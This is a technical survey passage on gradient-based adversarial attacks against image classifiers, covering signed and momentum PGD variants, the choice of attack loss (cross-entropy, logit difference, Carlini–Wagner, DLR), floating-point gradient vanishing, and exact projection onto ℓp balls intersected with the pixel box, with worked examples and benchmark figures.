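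Textbook projected gradient descent uses the gradient itself, not its sign. The paper uses the sign because it makes the step size easier to set. With a raw gradient, the distance moved depends on how steep the loss is, while a signed step moves each coordinate by exactly α. Later evidence supports normalising the gradient in some form. Cinà and colleagues found that in nearly all the top-ranked attacks in their benchmark, the length of the step does not depend on the length of the gradient.

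Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, relate the two versions by writing sign(g_i) as g_i/|g_i|. A signed step is then an ordinary gradient step in which coordinate i has its own step size, α/|g_i|. This step size grows as the slope flattens, which is the opposite of what one wants near a maximum, and Tao and colleagues warn that the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply. For example, the loss s − 2s² from the discussion of FGSM peaks at s = 0.25. Signed steps of 0.1 from zero reach 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then alternate between 0.2 and 0.3 indefinitely. Ordinary gradient steps with α = 0.1 close 40% of the remaining distance each time and converge to the peak. The failure to converge is often harmless for an attack, because the attacker needs a misclassified point, not the exact maximum.

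### The momentum method

Both methods above forget each gradient as soon as they have used it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, add a memory that starts at s_0 = 0 and accumulates past gradients:

s_{t+1} = μ s_t + g_t / ‖g_t‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(s_{t+1}).

The decay factor μ gives a gradient from k steps ago a weight of μ^k, so μ = 1 weights all gradients equally and μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method. Dong, Liao and colleagues noticed that the size of the gradient varies a lot between iterations. Each gradient is therefore divided by its ℓ1 norm before it is added, since otherwise one large gradient could outweigh the rest of the history. Under an ℓ2 limit, the second line uses s_{t+1}/‖s_{t+1}‖₂ in place of the sign.

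They also set α = ε/T. T steps of that size can't move any coordinate further than ε in total, so the attack needs no projection to stay within ε, though it must still keep pixels in their valid range. The drawback is that a coordinate changes by the full ε only if it moves in the same direction at every step.

Dong, Liao and colleagues compared FGSM with iterative attacks, with and without momentum, using images made to fool Inception v3. FGSM succeeded against that network 72.3% of the time, and both iterative attacks succeeded 100.0% of the time. They then tested the same images on Inception v4, which the attacks had not used. FGSM succeeded on 28.2%, the plain iterative attack on 22.8% and the momentum attack on 48.8%. So repeated steps fitted the perturbation more closely to one model and made it transfer slightly worse, and adding momentum more than reversed that loss. It is hard to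 tell from these numbers whether momentum also helps against the model under attack, because the plain iterative attack already reached 100.0% there.

Tao and colleagues use the same notation to describe a variant with Nesterov momentum, which takes the gradient at x_t + α s_t, the point the attack would reach by following the memory s_t alone. This variant fits the general rule only if the rule allows g_t to be computed at a point near x_t that depends on s_t.

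The table puts FGSM and the three iterative methods side by side, in their ℓ∞ versions.

| | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Projected gradient descent | Momentum method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start x_0 | x | x | random point within ε of x | x |
| Memory | none | none | none | s_{t+1} = μ s_t + g_t/‖g_t‖₁ |
| Direction | sign(g_0) | sign(g_t) | sign(g_t) | sign(s_{t+1}) |
| Step size α | ε | 1 (pixels 0–255) | 0.01 on MNIST (pixels 0–1), 2 on CIFAR-10 (pixels 0–255) | ε/T |
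| Steps T | 1 | smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε | 40 on MNIST, 7 or 20 on CIFAR-10 | chosen by the attacker |
| Projection | pixel range only | budget and pixel range | budget and pixel range | pixel range only |

### An example with two coordinates

Take an "image" with two pixels, both at 0.5, and let u and v be the changes to them. Suppose the classifier's margin near this image is

m = 0.1 − u − 0.2v + 10uv,

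and the budget is ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞. The attack uses the negative margin as its loss, so the loss gradient is (1 − 10v, 0.2 − 10u).

At the start the gradient is (1, 0.2). Both components are positive, so FGSM moves to (u, v) = (0.1, 0.1). The linear approximation gives a margin of 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.02 = −0.02 there, which would be a success. But it omits the term 10uv, which adds 0.1, so the true margin is 0.08 and the attack fails.

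Signed steps of 0.04 go differently:

| t | (u, v) | Margin | Loss gradient | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.100 | (1, 0.2) | +, + |
| 1 | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.068 | (0.6, −0.2) | +, − |
| 2 | (0.08, 0) | 0.020 | (1, −0.6) | +, − |
| 3 | (0.10, −0.04) | −0.032 | (1.4, −0.8) | +, − |

The first step moves in the same direction as FGSM, but less far. The gradient in v then changes sign, because raising v no longer lowers the margin once u is above 0.02. The second step therefore returns v to zero. The third step would reach (0.12, −0.04), but the projection reduces u to 0.10. The margin is now negative, so the classifier mislabels the image (0.60, 0.46). Without a stopping test, the attack would continue to (0.10, −0.08) and then (0.10, −0.10), where the margin is −0.08, the lowest value in the feasible set.

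FGSM would still have failed with a shorter single step, because the margin along its diagonal, where u = v, is 0.1 − 1.2u + 10u², which never drops below 0.064. The attack has to change direction, and finding the new direction requires computing a second gradient. This would have helped even at (0.1, 0.1), where FGSM failed. The gradient there is (0, −0.8), and three more signed steps of 0.04 bring the margin down to −0.016.

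Momentum slows the attack in this example because it smooths the path where a sharp turn is needed. Both methods use steps of 0.03, with the projection in place of the rule α = ε/T. The basic iterative method succeeds at the third step, at (0.09, −0.03) with a margin of −0.011. The momentum method with μ = 1 retains the first gradient's positive v-component at its second step, so it continues up the diagonal to (0.06, 0.06). It turns one step late, reaches a margin of exactly zero at the fourth step, and succeeds at the fifth.

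### Attacks as combinations of parts

If known attacks are settings of one rule, other settings may give unpublished attacks, and Sheatsley and colleagues tried these systematically. They divide an attack into a "surface", which turns the model's derivatives into a direction, and a "traveler", which moves the input. The surface starts from the Jacobian and adds three choices, and the traveler has three more.

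| Component | Options | Place in the update rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 | the gradient g_t |
| Saliency map | 3 | reshapes g_t before the step |
| Norm | 3 (ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | the direction d |
| Random start | on or off | the starting point x_0 |
| Change of variables | on or off | takes over the pixel-range part of Π |
| Optimiser | 4 | the memory s_t and the step size α_t |

Multiplying the options gives 4 · 3 · 3 · 2 · 2 · 4 = 576 attacks, of which eight were already known. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent differ in one component, the random start. The components do not include the stopping test or the choice of which point to return.

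In this setting, a saliency map is a rule for condensing the rows of the Jacobian into one vector. The map used by the JSMA attack, for example, gives a pixel the value zero if changing it would move the true class's score and the total of the other scores in the same direction. The DeepFool attack finds the class whose decision boundary is nearest under the linear approximation and uses the difference between that class's row and the true class's row. The third option is to use the gradient unchanged.

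For ℓ0, the step changes only the coordinate whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value, moving it in the direction of that entry's sign. This is also the steepest-ascent direction for ℓ1. An ℓ0 constraint limits how many coordinates change but not how far each one moves, so the step size must be set separately.

The optimisers differ mainly in what they store from earlier steps. Plain gradient steps store nothing, while Adam, a standard training algorithm, adapts the step size separately for each coordinate. The optimiser from Auto-PGD, an attack with automatic step sizes, stores the previous point and adds a quarter of the last movement to three quarters of the new step. The optimiser from the FAB attack pulls the point back towards the original image whenever the model already misclassifies the point.

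Sheatsley and colleagues ran all 576 attacks on an MNIST network for up to 1,000 iterations and recorded the perturbation each one needed to bring accuracy below 1%. For ℓ∞, the best new combination needed 0.22, the best known attack (a version of Auto-PGD) 0.24, the basic iterative method 0.28, and projected gradient descent 0.29, so the random start in projected gradient descent did not help on this network. The gap between the best new combination and the best known attack was wider for ℓ2, where they needed 0.12 and 0.24. In ℓ0 attacks, a random start used up most of the budget before the first step because it changes nearly every pixel. The change of variables made ℓ∞ attacks worse.

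As Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge, the 1% threshold is harsh. DeepFool and FAB reduced accuracy with less ℓ2 perturbation than almost any other attack, but never got it below 1%, so they count as failures in the ranking. Across seven datasets, the order of the 576 attacks also changed with the data, the norm and how the model was trained, and no attack was best at every budget.

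## The loss function that supplies the gradient

An attacker wants a misclassified input, but the gradient of the classification error, which is 1 when f(x′) ≠ y and 0 when f(x′) = y, is useless for finding one. The error is 0 wherever the classifier is right and jumps to 1 at the decision boundary, so the gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it doesn't exist. For example, images with margins of 0.001 and 10 both have an error of 0 and a gradient of zero, although the first is much closer to being misclassified.

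Attacks therefore maximise a loss that changes gradually with the input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, comes from training, where the same problem arises. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that cross-entropy suits training better than attacks. The loss is an upper bound on the error, so minimising it in training also limits the error. Maximising it in an attack does not guarantee that the error increases.

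### Four losses under one sign convention

The table gives the four losses in a form that the attack increases, even when it is targeted. The symbols z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits.

| Loss | Untargeted | Targeted at y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | log p_y′ |
| Logit difference | (max over c ≠ y of z_c) − z_y | z_y′ − (max over c ≠ y′ of z_c) |
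| Carlini–Wagner loss with confidence κ | the logit difference or κ, whichever is smaller | the targeted logit difference or κ, whichever is smaller |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | ((max over c ≠ y of z_c) − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)) | (z_y′ − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2) |

The untargeted logit difference is the margin with its sign reversed. Carlini and Wagner introduced a capped, targeted version in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Once the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, the loss stops rising and its gradient becomes zero. This is useful in their full attack, which also tries to shrink the perturbation. A larger κ gives more confident misclassifications, while at κ = 0 the loss stops rising at the decision boundary. In many later papers, "CW loss" refers to the logit difference without the cap.

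Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed the DLR loss to stay the same when every logit is shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive constant, since neither operation changes the predicted class. The added constant cancels in both differences, and the multiplier cancels in the ratio. For example, if the first class is the true one, the logits 2, 1 and −1 give a loss of −1/3, and so do 200, 100 and −100.

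The denominator of the targeted DLR uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, where the untargeted version uses only the third-largest. This prevents the gradient from vanishing when the true class ranks first and the target third. In that case, the untargeted denominator would make the ratio (z_y′ − z_y)/(z_y − z_y′), which is −1 whatever the logits are, so the gradient would be zero. The untargeted version needs at least three classes and the targeted version at least four.

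The sign of the loss varies between papers, and sometimes within one. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) gives a targeted CW loss that the attack must minimize and a targeted DLR loss that it must maximize. An untargeted attack with the wrong sign makes the classifier more confident in the true class, and a targeted attack with the wrong sign makes it less likely to choose the target.

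### Does the value show whether the input is misclassified?

A higher cross-entropy loss often doesn't correspond to misclassification, so the point with the highest loss can be the wrong one for an attack to return. For example, with the true class listed first, the probabilities (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) give a loss of 0.80 and a correct prediction, while (0.48, 0.51, 0.01) give a lower loss of 0.73 and an error.

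Cross-entropy depends only on p_y, the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If p_y is above 1/2, no other class can match it, so the prediction is correct. If p_y is below 1/C, where C is the number of classes, some other class must be above 1/C, so the prediction is wrong. A loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 therefore means the prediction is correct, and a loss above log C means it is wrong. Between those values, it could be either. With two classes this range disappears. With ten classes it runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and with the thousand classes of ImageNet from 0.69 to 6.91.

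Robey and colleagues give an example that spans this range. In one output, every class has a probability of about 1/C, with the true class slightly ahead. In another, the true class has just under 1/2 and a single other class has just over 1/2. On ImageNet, the first output is correct but has a loss of about 6.9, while the second is a misclassification with a loss of about 0.69. They conclude that an attack on cross-entropy can fail even if it finds the exact maximum, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument. Both texts add that the maximum loss can be arbitrarily large while the error is still zero. For cross-entropy this requires the number of classes to grow, because a loss above log C always means a misclassification.

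(The bound itself also needs some care. An error forces p_y to 1/2 or below, so cross-entropy is at least 0.69 on every error. It is an upper bound on the 0-or-1 error only if one takes logarithms to base 2, which raises 0.69 to 1.)

The logit difference is positive when the input is misclassified, negative when it is classified correctly, and zero at a tie. Robey and colleagues use this to prove that maximising the logit difference also maximises the classification error. If the highest value over the feasible set is positive, the point where it occurs is an adversarial example. If the highest value is negative, every point in the set is classified correctly, so no adversarial example exists. The proof needs the true maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network aren't guaranteed to find.

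The Carlini–Wagner loss has the same sign as the logit difference when κ > 0. At κ = 0, the loss is never positive, and a value of zero can mean either a success or a tie.

The untargeted DLR also has the sign of the logit difference, because its denominator is positive unless the top three logits are equal. It lies between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction. The targeted DLR compares the target only with the true class, so a positive value guarantees an untargeted success but not a targeted one. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, the target 2, and two other classes 3 and 0. The loss is (2 − 1)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4, but the classifier predicts the class with logit 3.

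### The gradient of cross-entropy

In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

L = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_C)).

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is p_c. The chain rule then gives

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + sum over c ≠ y of p_c ∇ₓz_c.

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of the other p_c, and the terms can be grouped in pairs:

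∇ₓL = sum over c ≠ y of p_c ∇ₓ(z_c − z_y).

In the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, each wrong class adds a direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. If the true class has logit 2 and the two wrong classes have logits 1 and −1, the weights are 0.26 and 0.04. The logit difference instead gives a weight of 1 to the wrong class with the higher logit and 0 to the other.

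A targeted attack can get stuck when its loss ignores every competing class except the strongest. Lin and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with the logit difference on a CIFAR-10 image, with class 7 as the target. Over 40 iterations, the most probable class alternated between 8 and 9. Each time the attack lowered the probability of one, the other rose, and class 7 never became the most probable. On one adversarially trained model, 226 of 512 images had some ε at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times. On another model, 265 images did.

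Their remedy, the minimal difference loss, pushes down every class that is level with the target or ahead of it. In the sign convention used here it is

−(sum over all c of max(z_c + τ − z_y′, 0)),

where τ = 10⁻¹⁵ handles ties. With this loss, Auto-PGD found on average 0.5–12.3% more adversarial examples than with the other losses, depending on the dataset and model. The logit difference had still been the best of the three older losses on six of their seven CIFAR-10 models and on their ImageNet model.

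For untargeted attacks, Robey and colleagues avoid the switching by running a separate attack for each wrong class c. Each attack maximises z_c − z_y, and they keep the best result. This takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and would take 999 on ImageNet.

### When the gradient vanishes

The weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain of the true class. With two classes and a logit gap of m = z_1 − z_2, where class 1 is true, the formula reduces to

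∇ₓL = ∇ₓ(z_2 − z_1) / (1 + exp(m)).

The factor 1/(1 + exp(m)) is 0.12 at a gap of m = 2, 5 × 10⁻⁵ at a gap of 10, and 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a gap of 20. An attack that moves by α times the raw gradient would hardly move at a gap of 20.

Taking the sign removes the effect of the factor in exact arithmetic. Because the factor is positive, sign(∇ₓL) equals sign(∇ₓ(z_2 − z_1)) however small the factor is. Dividing the gradient by its ℓ2 norm also removes the factor. With more than two classes, both operations remove the common shrinkage but keep the relative weights of the wrong classes.

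However, taking the sign of the gradient can't recover information lost to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so at a gap of 20, p_1 = 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1. If the program computes the true class's weight as 1 − p_1, it gets zero, while the other class's weight remains 2 × 10⁻⁹. This changes the direction of the gradient. If ∇ₓz_1 = (−1, 3) and ∇ₓz_2 = (1, 1), the correct gradient is proportional to (2, −2), with signs (+, −), and a signed step of α narrows the gap by about 4α. The rounded gradient is proportional to (1, 1), with signs (+, +), and a signed step of α doesn't narrow the gap.

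When the gap exceeds about 103, the probability of the wrong class is also too small for a 32-bit number and underflows to zero. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero.

Croce and Hein divided the logits of a 2019 CIFAR-10 model by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which changes none of its predictions. They then ran 100 iterations of projected gradient descent on cross-entropy at ε = 0.031, using 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits alone made the attack much more effective.

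In a targeted attack, the gradient vanishes only after the target class y′ has nearly all the probability. The gradient of log p_y′ is the sum over c ≠ y′ of p_c ∇ₓ(z_y′ − z_c), and the weights p_c add up to 1 − p_y′. When the classifier gives the true class a probability near 1, p_y′ is tiny, so the weights add up to almost 1 and the gradient is at nearly full strength.

In practice, targeted attacks can still start with a zero gradient. Carlini and Wagner found this on networks trained by defensive distillation, a proposed defence that increased the average ℓ1 norm of the logits to 482, from 5.8 in an ordinary network. In most cases the probabilities of the wrong classes rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradient. The likely cause is that the loss takes the logarithm of a probability after it has rounded to zero, which loses information that the logits still contain.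 Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax fixed the L-BFGS attack, but FGSM still failed, for reasons Carlini and Wagner could not explain.

The choice of loss also matters on models without such extreme logits. Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The figures are average robust accuracies (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack), so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

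| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss shifted results by 4 to 5.5 points, compared with at most 2 for changing the algorithm. On individual models, the logit-difference loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and at most 5% better. For ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

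Cinà and colleagues found a much larger gap on ImageNet between two implementations of Auto-PGD. On a scale where 100% matches the best result of all the attacks combined, the implementation that used DLR by default scored 97% for ℓ∞, and the one that used cross-entropy scored 39.1%. The loss may not fully explain the gap, since the same two implementations gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

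In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks. They wanted a function that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier predicts the target. Their attack lowers this function, whereas the convention above is to raise the loss. Let D_p be the highest probability among the other classes minus p_y′, and let D_z be the same difference in logits. The softplus function, log(1 + exp(s)), is a smooth version of max(s, 0).

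They tested each objective on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each one they tried 20 values of the constant that weighs the objective against the size of the perturbation, and ran 10,000 iterations of the Adam optimiser per value. The results below are for randomly chosen targets, with a change of variables to keep pixels in range.

| Objective | Formula | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 perturbation (successes only) |
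|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 1 − cross-entropy for y′ (as printed) | 100% | 4.35 |
| f_2 | max(D_p, 0) | 44% | 3.22 |
| f_3 | softplus(D_p) − log 2 | 44% | 3.47 |
| f_4 | max(0.5 − p_y′, 0) | 55% | 4.03 |
| f_5 | −log(2p_y′ − 2) (as printed) | 100% | 3.58 |
| f_6 | max(D_z, 0) | 100% | 3.47 |
| f_7 | softplus(D_z) − log 2 | 100% | 3.53 |

Two of the formulas can't be right as printed. Lowering f_1 would raise the cross-entropy for the target and so move the input away from the target class, and f_5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. Not all seven meet the stated condition, either. For instance, f_4 remains positive when the target is the most likely class with a probability of 0.4.

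Cross-entropy succeeded on every instance, with perturbations about 25% larger than those of f_6, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer. The objectives f_2, f_3 and f_4 failed on roughly half the instances. Their average perturbations look small partly because the averages exclude these failures, which were probably the harder instances. For the hardest target class of each image, the success rate of f_2 fell to 18%, while f_6 still reached 100%. Carlini and Wagner chose f_6 and added κ to it.

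Their explanation concerns the weighting constant. The target's logit rises almost linearly from an image to its adversarial counterpart, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to get the attack moving is therefore far too large later, and the attack no longer keeps the perturbation small. This explanation fits f_4, which uses the probability directly, but fits cross-entropy (f_1) less well because the logarithm cancels the flat start. The paper's derivation switches between f_1 and f_4, so it is unclear which one they measured.

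### The 2025 analysis of rounding error

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study how much to rescale the logits to keep rounding error small. They multiply every logit by t/Δ, where Δ is the current gap between the two highest logits, and then apply cross-entropy. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Their loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes the best t at every iteration, whereas the earlier MIFPE loss ("minimise the impact of floating-point error") fixes t = 1.

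The analysis assumes a worst-case absolute error of 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻²³ or 2⁻⁵² for 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers, and divides it by the size of the gradient term that matters most to the attack. While an untargeted attack has yet to succeed, that term has the coefficient

(t/Δ)(1 − p_y),

where p_y is the true class's probability after rescaling. A small t makes the first factor small, and a large t makes the second factor small, so the best value lies in between. With two classes the coefficient is t/(Δ(1 + exp(t))), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. At t = 1 it is only about 3% lower, so there is little room for improvement over MIFPE in this case.

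Yu and colleagues separate successful from unsuccessful attacks, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. For a targeted attack that has succeeded, the coefficient has a peak of the same kind. For an untargeted attack that has succeeded, or a targeted one that has not, the coefficient keeps growing with t, and underflow sets the limit. Yu and colleagues put the largest safe logit gap after rescaling at 16.6, 103.3 and 744.4 for the three number formats. These are the natural logarithms of 2²⁴, 2¹⁴⁹ and 2¹⁰⁷⁴, whose reciprocals are the smallest positive numbers the formats can store.

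The experiments cover untargeted attacks only. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent with momentum on 30 combinations of model and norm, changing only the loss. They compared the results with published figures from AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that uses at least 4,900 iterations. These are some of the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
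|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Uncovering limits (largest model) | 91.10% | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| MMA training | 83.28% | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Croce and Hein rescaled the logits of the neural level sets model. Attacks using cross-entropy lower this model's measured accuracy by only about two points, but the real drop is more than forty. The plain logit difference reveals this drop slightly better than either rescaled loss.

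On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ tests, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points compared with cross-entropy. The logit difference did better than cross-entropy on 11 of them and worse on three. T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points across all 15 models, and it was slightly worse than MIFPE on both ImageNet models. The paper says that both rescaled losses consistently beat cross-entropy. For one MNIST model, however, it lists accuracies of 93.06% under cross-entropy and 93.07% under T-MIFPE, but also states an improvement of 0.19 points.

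Rounding clearly explains the result for neural level sets, where the gradients are mostly zero. It is less certain that rounding explains the gains of two or three points elsewhere, because rescaling the logits also changes the weights of the wrong classes, and so the direction of the attack, even in exact arithmetic. The comparison doesn't include a run of ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic, which would help separate the two effects.

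## Constraints on the input and projection

An iterative attack may only return inputs from its feasible set S, the overlap of two simpler sets. One is the ℓp ball of radius ε around the original image x, and the other is the box [0,1]^d of valid images:

S = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε} ∩ [0,1]^d.

(An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, with no fixed ε, has only the box to stay in.)

After a gradient step to a point u, the projection z = Π(u) is the point of S nearest to u in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the ball. For p ≥ 1, the ball and the box are both convex, meaning each contains the line segment between any two of its points. Their overlap S is therefore convex too, and exactly one of its points is nearest to u.

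### Projecting onto one set

If a gradient step moves a two-pixel image from x = (0.9, 0.5) to u = (1.3, 0.8), it changes the pixels by 0.4 and 0.3.

For the box, the projection clips each pixel to the valid range:

z_i = min(max(u_i, 0), 1).

This gives (1, 0.8). The ℓ∞ ball is also a box, centred on x, so its projection clips too:

z_i = min(max(u_i, x_i − ε), x_i + ε).

With ε = 0.2 the result is (1.1, 0.7).

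For the ℓ2 ball, the projection shortens the perturbation without turning it. If ‖u − x‖₂ is more than ε, then

z = x + ε · (u − x)/‖u − x‖₂.

The perturbation here has length 0.5, so ε = 0.25 halves it and gives (1.1, 0.65).

The ℓ1 ball is less obvious. The projection takes the same amount λ off the size of every change, and stops at zero where a change is smaller than λ:

z_i = x_i + sign(u_i − x_i) · max(|u_i − x_i| − λ, 0).

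If the changes add up to ε or less, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the number that makes the remaining changes add up to exactly ε. With ε = 0.3, taking λ = 0.2 off each change leaves 0.2 and 0.1, so the projection is (1.1, 0.6). With ε = 0.1, λ is 0.3 and the second pixel returns to its original value. The ℓ1 projection often undoes small changes completely, which the ℓ2 projection never does.

### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

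Projecting onto each of the three balls left the first pixel at 1.1, which is not a valid value. The obvious fix is to clip the result to the box of valid inputs.

For an ℓ∞ constraint, clipping each pixel to [x_i − ε, x_i + ε] and then to [0, 1] gives the exact projection onto the set of allowed inputs. Each pixel can take any value from max(x_i − ε, 0) to min(x_i + ε, 1), regardless of the other pixels. The squared distance to the point u being projected is a sum with one term per pixel, so clipping each u_i to its allowed interval gives the nearest allowed point. Clipping a number to two overlapping intervals in turn, in either order, gives the same result as clipping it to their overlap.

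For ℓ2 and ℓ1, clipping afterwards still gives a point of S, because it only moves pixels towards x. But it is generally not the nearest point:

| Ball | Ball only | Ball, then box | Exact projection onto S | Budget left unused by clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.2 | (1.1, 0.7) | (1, 0.7) | (1, 0.7) | none |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.25 | (1.1, 0.65) | (1, 0.65) | (1, 0.729) | 0.07 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.3 | (1.1, 0.6) | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0.7) | 0.1 |

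The ball projection shrinks the second pixel's change to allow for a change in the first pixel that clipping to the box then removes. The exact projection shrinks the second pixel's change less. For ℓ2, it divides all the changes by a common factor and then clips them, choosing the factor so that the clipped perturbation has size ε.

Clipping first and then projecting onto the ball can also miss the exact projection. In the ℓ1 case, clipping gives (1, 0.8) and the ball projection then gives (0.95, 0.75). This point uses the whole budget but is 0.354 from u, while the exact projection is 0.316 from u.

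### What *Mind the Box* changed for ℓ1

Two earlier ℓ1 versions of projected gradient descent, SLIDE and the one in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, project onto the ball and then clip instead of computing the exact projection. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein prove that the resulting point is never further from x in ℓ1 distance than the exact projection, and that it is strictly closer under fairly weak conditions. When it is closer, the attack misses parts of the feasible set.

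Their exact method starts from γ_i, the distance between x_i and the end of the pixel range in the direction of the step. The size of the final change in pixel i is

w_i = min(max(|u_i − x_i| − λ, 0), γ_i),

and λ is again either 0 or the value that makes the w_i add up to ε. In the example, γ = (0.1, 0.5) and λ = 0.1, so the changes are 0.1 and 0.2. To find λ in general, one uses the fact that the total of the w_i falls in straight pieces as λ grows. The pieces meet at the 2d values |u_i − x_i| and |u_i − x_i| − γ_i. Sorting these values and walking along them until the total reaches ε takes on the order of d log d operations, the same as for the ℓ1 ball alone.

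The box matters most for ℓ1 because ℓ1 budgets are large. Croce and Hein use ε = 12 for CIFAR-10, compared with the usual 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates changes each by only 0.009. SLIDE changes 31 coordinates at a time, so an ℓ1 step of 12 split evenly among them moves each by 0.39, and many will leave the pixel range. In a simulation with random images and steps, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ℓ1 ball, but the shortcut ended far inside it when steps changed fewer than about 50 coordinates.

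On two CIFAR-10 models, replacing the shortcut with the exact projection improved nearly every attack tested. The gain was slight for the two older attacks and large for the new one. The new attack also runs the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, and the rest in the ball of radius ε, projecting each time the radius changes. The points of highest loss probably lie on edges and corners of S, which are slow to reach from within S but lie in the interior of a larger ball.

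With 100 iterations, the full attack left robust accuracy 1.4 to 11.7 points lower than SLIDE did on 11 of 12 models. On the twelfth, whose defence makes gradients uninformative, it left robust accuracy 8.1 points higher. The full attack also adapts its step size and the number of coordinates it changes, so the projection accounts for only part of these differences.

### Three ways to keep pixels in range

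*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compares projection with two other ways of enforcing the box constraint. The three methods differ mainly in how they work with optimisers that use information from earlier steps.

Projection clips the pixels after each step but leaves the memory unchanged. Suppose a pixel is at 1, its memory is s = 5, and each step multiplies s by 0.9 and adds the new gradient. If the gradient changes to −1 and stays there, s goes to 3.5, 2.15, 0.94 and then −0.16, so the pixel stays at 1 for three steps after the gradient turns negative. Auto-PGD avoids some of this delay because its memory is the last movement between projected points, which is zero for a pixel stuck at 1.

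The second way is to clip inside the objective. The optimiser moves an unrestricted point v, and the model sees only clip(v). Nothing interferes with the memory now, but the derivative of clip(v_i) is zero once v_i is outside [0,1], so the classification loss can no longer bring the pixel back. Momentum makes this worse. With a decay factor of 0.9 and no further gradient, a pixel that has just left the range goes on for another nine times the length of its last step. (The attack in the paper also penalises the size of the perturbation. If it measures that size before clipping, the penalty still pulls the pixel back.)

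The third way is a change of variables:

x′_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every real w_i gives a valid pixel, and w can be updated by any optimiser, including those that use information from earlier steps. The drawback is that the slope of x′_i with respect to w_i is 2x′_i(1 − x′_i), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.02 at x′_i = 0.99 and zero at 0 and 1. A pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w_i, so the implementation has to adjust the formula slightly. The tanh enforces only the box constraint, so an attack with a fixed ε still needs a way to stay inside the ball.

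The earlier table of Carlini and Wagner's objectives gives their MNIST results with tanh. For three of those objectives, this one adds the other two methods, again with the mean ℓ2 perturbation of the successful attacks and the success rate:

| Objective | Tanh | Clipping in the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 (cross-entropy) | 4.35, 100% | 5.21, 100% | 4.11, 100% |
| f_2 (difference in probabilities) | 3.22, 44% | 8.99, 63% | 15.06, 74% |
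| f_6 (difference in logits) | 3.47, 100% | 4.11, 100% | 3.41, 100% |

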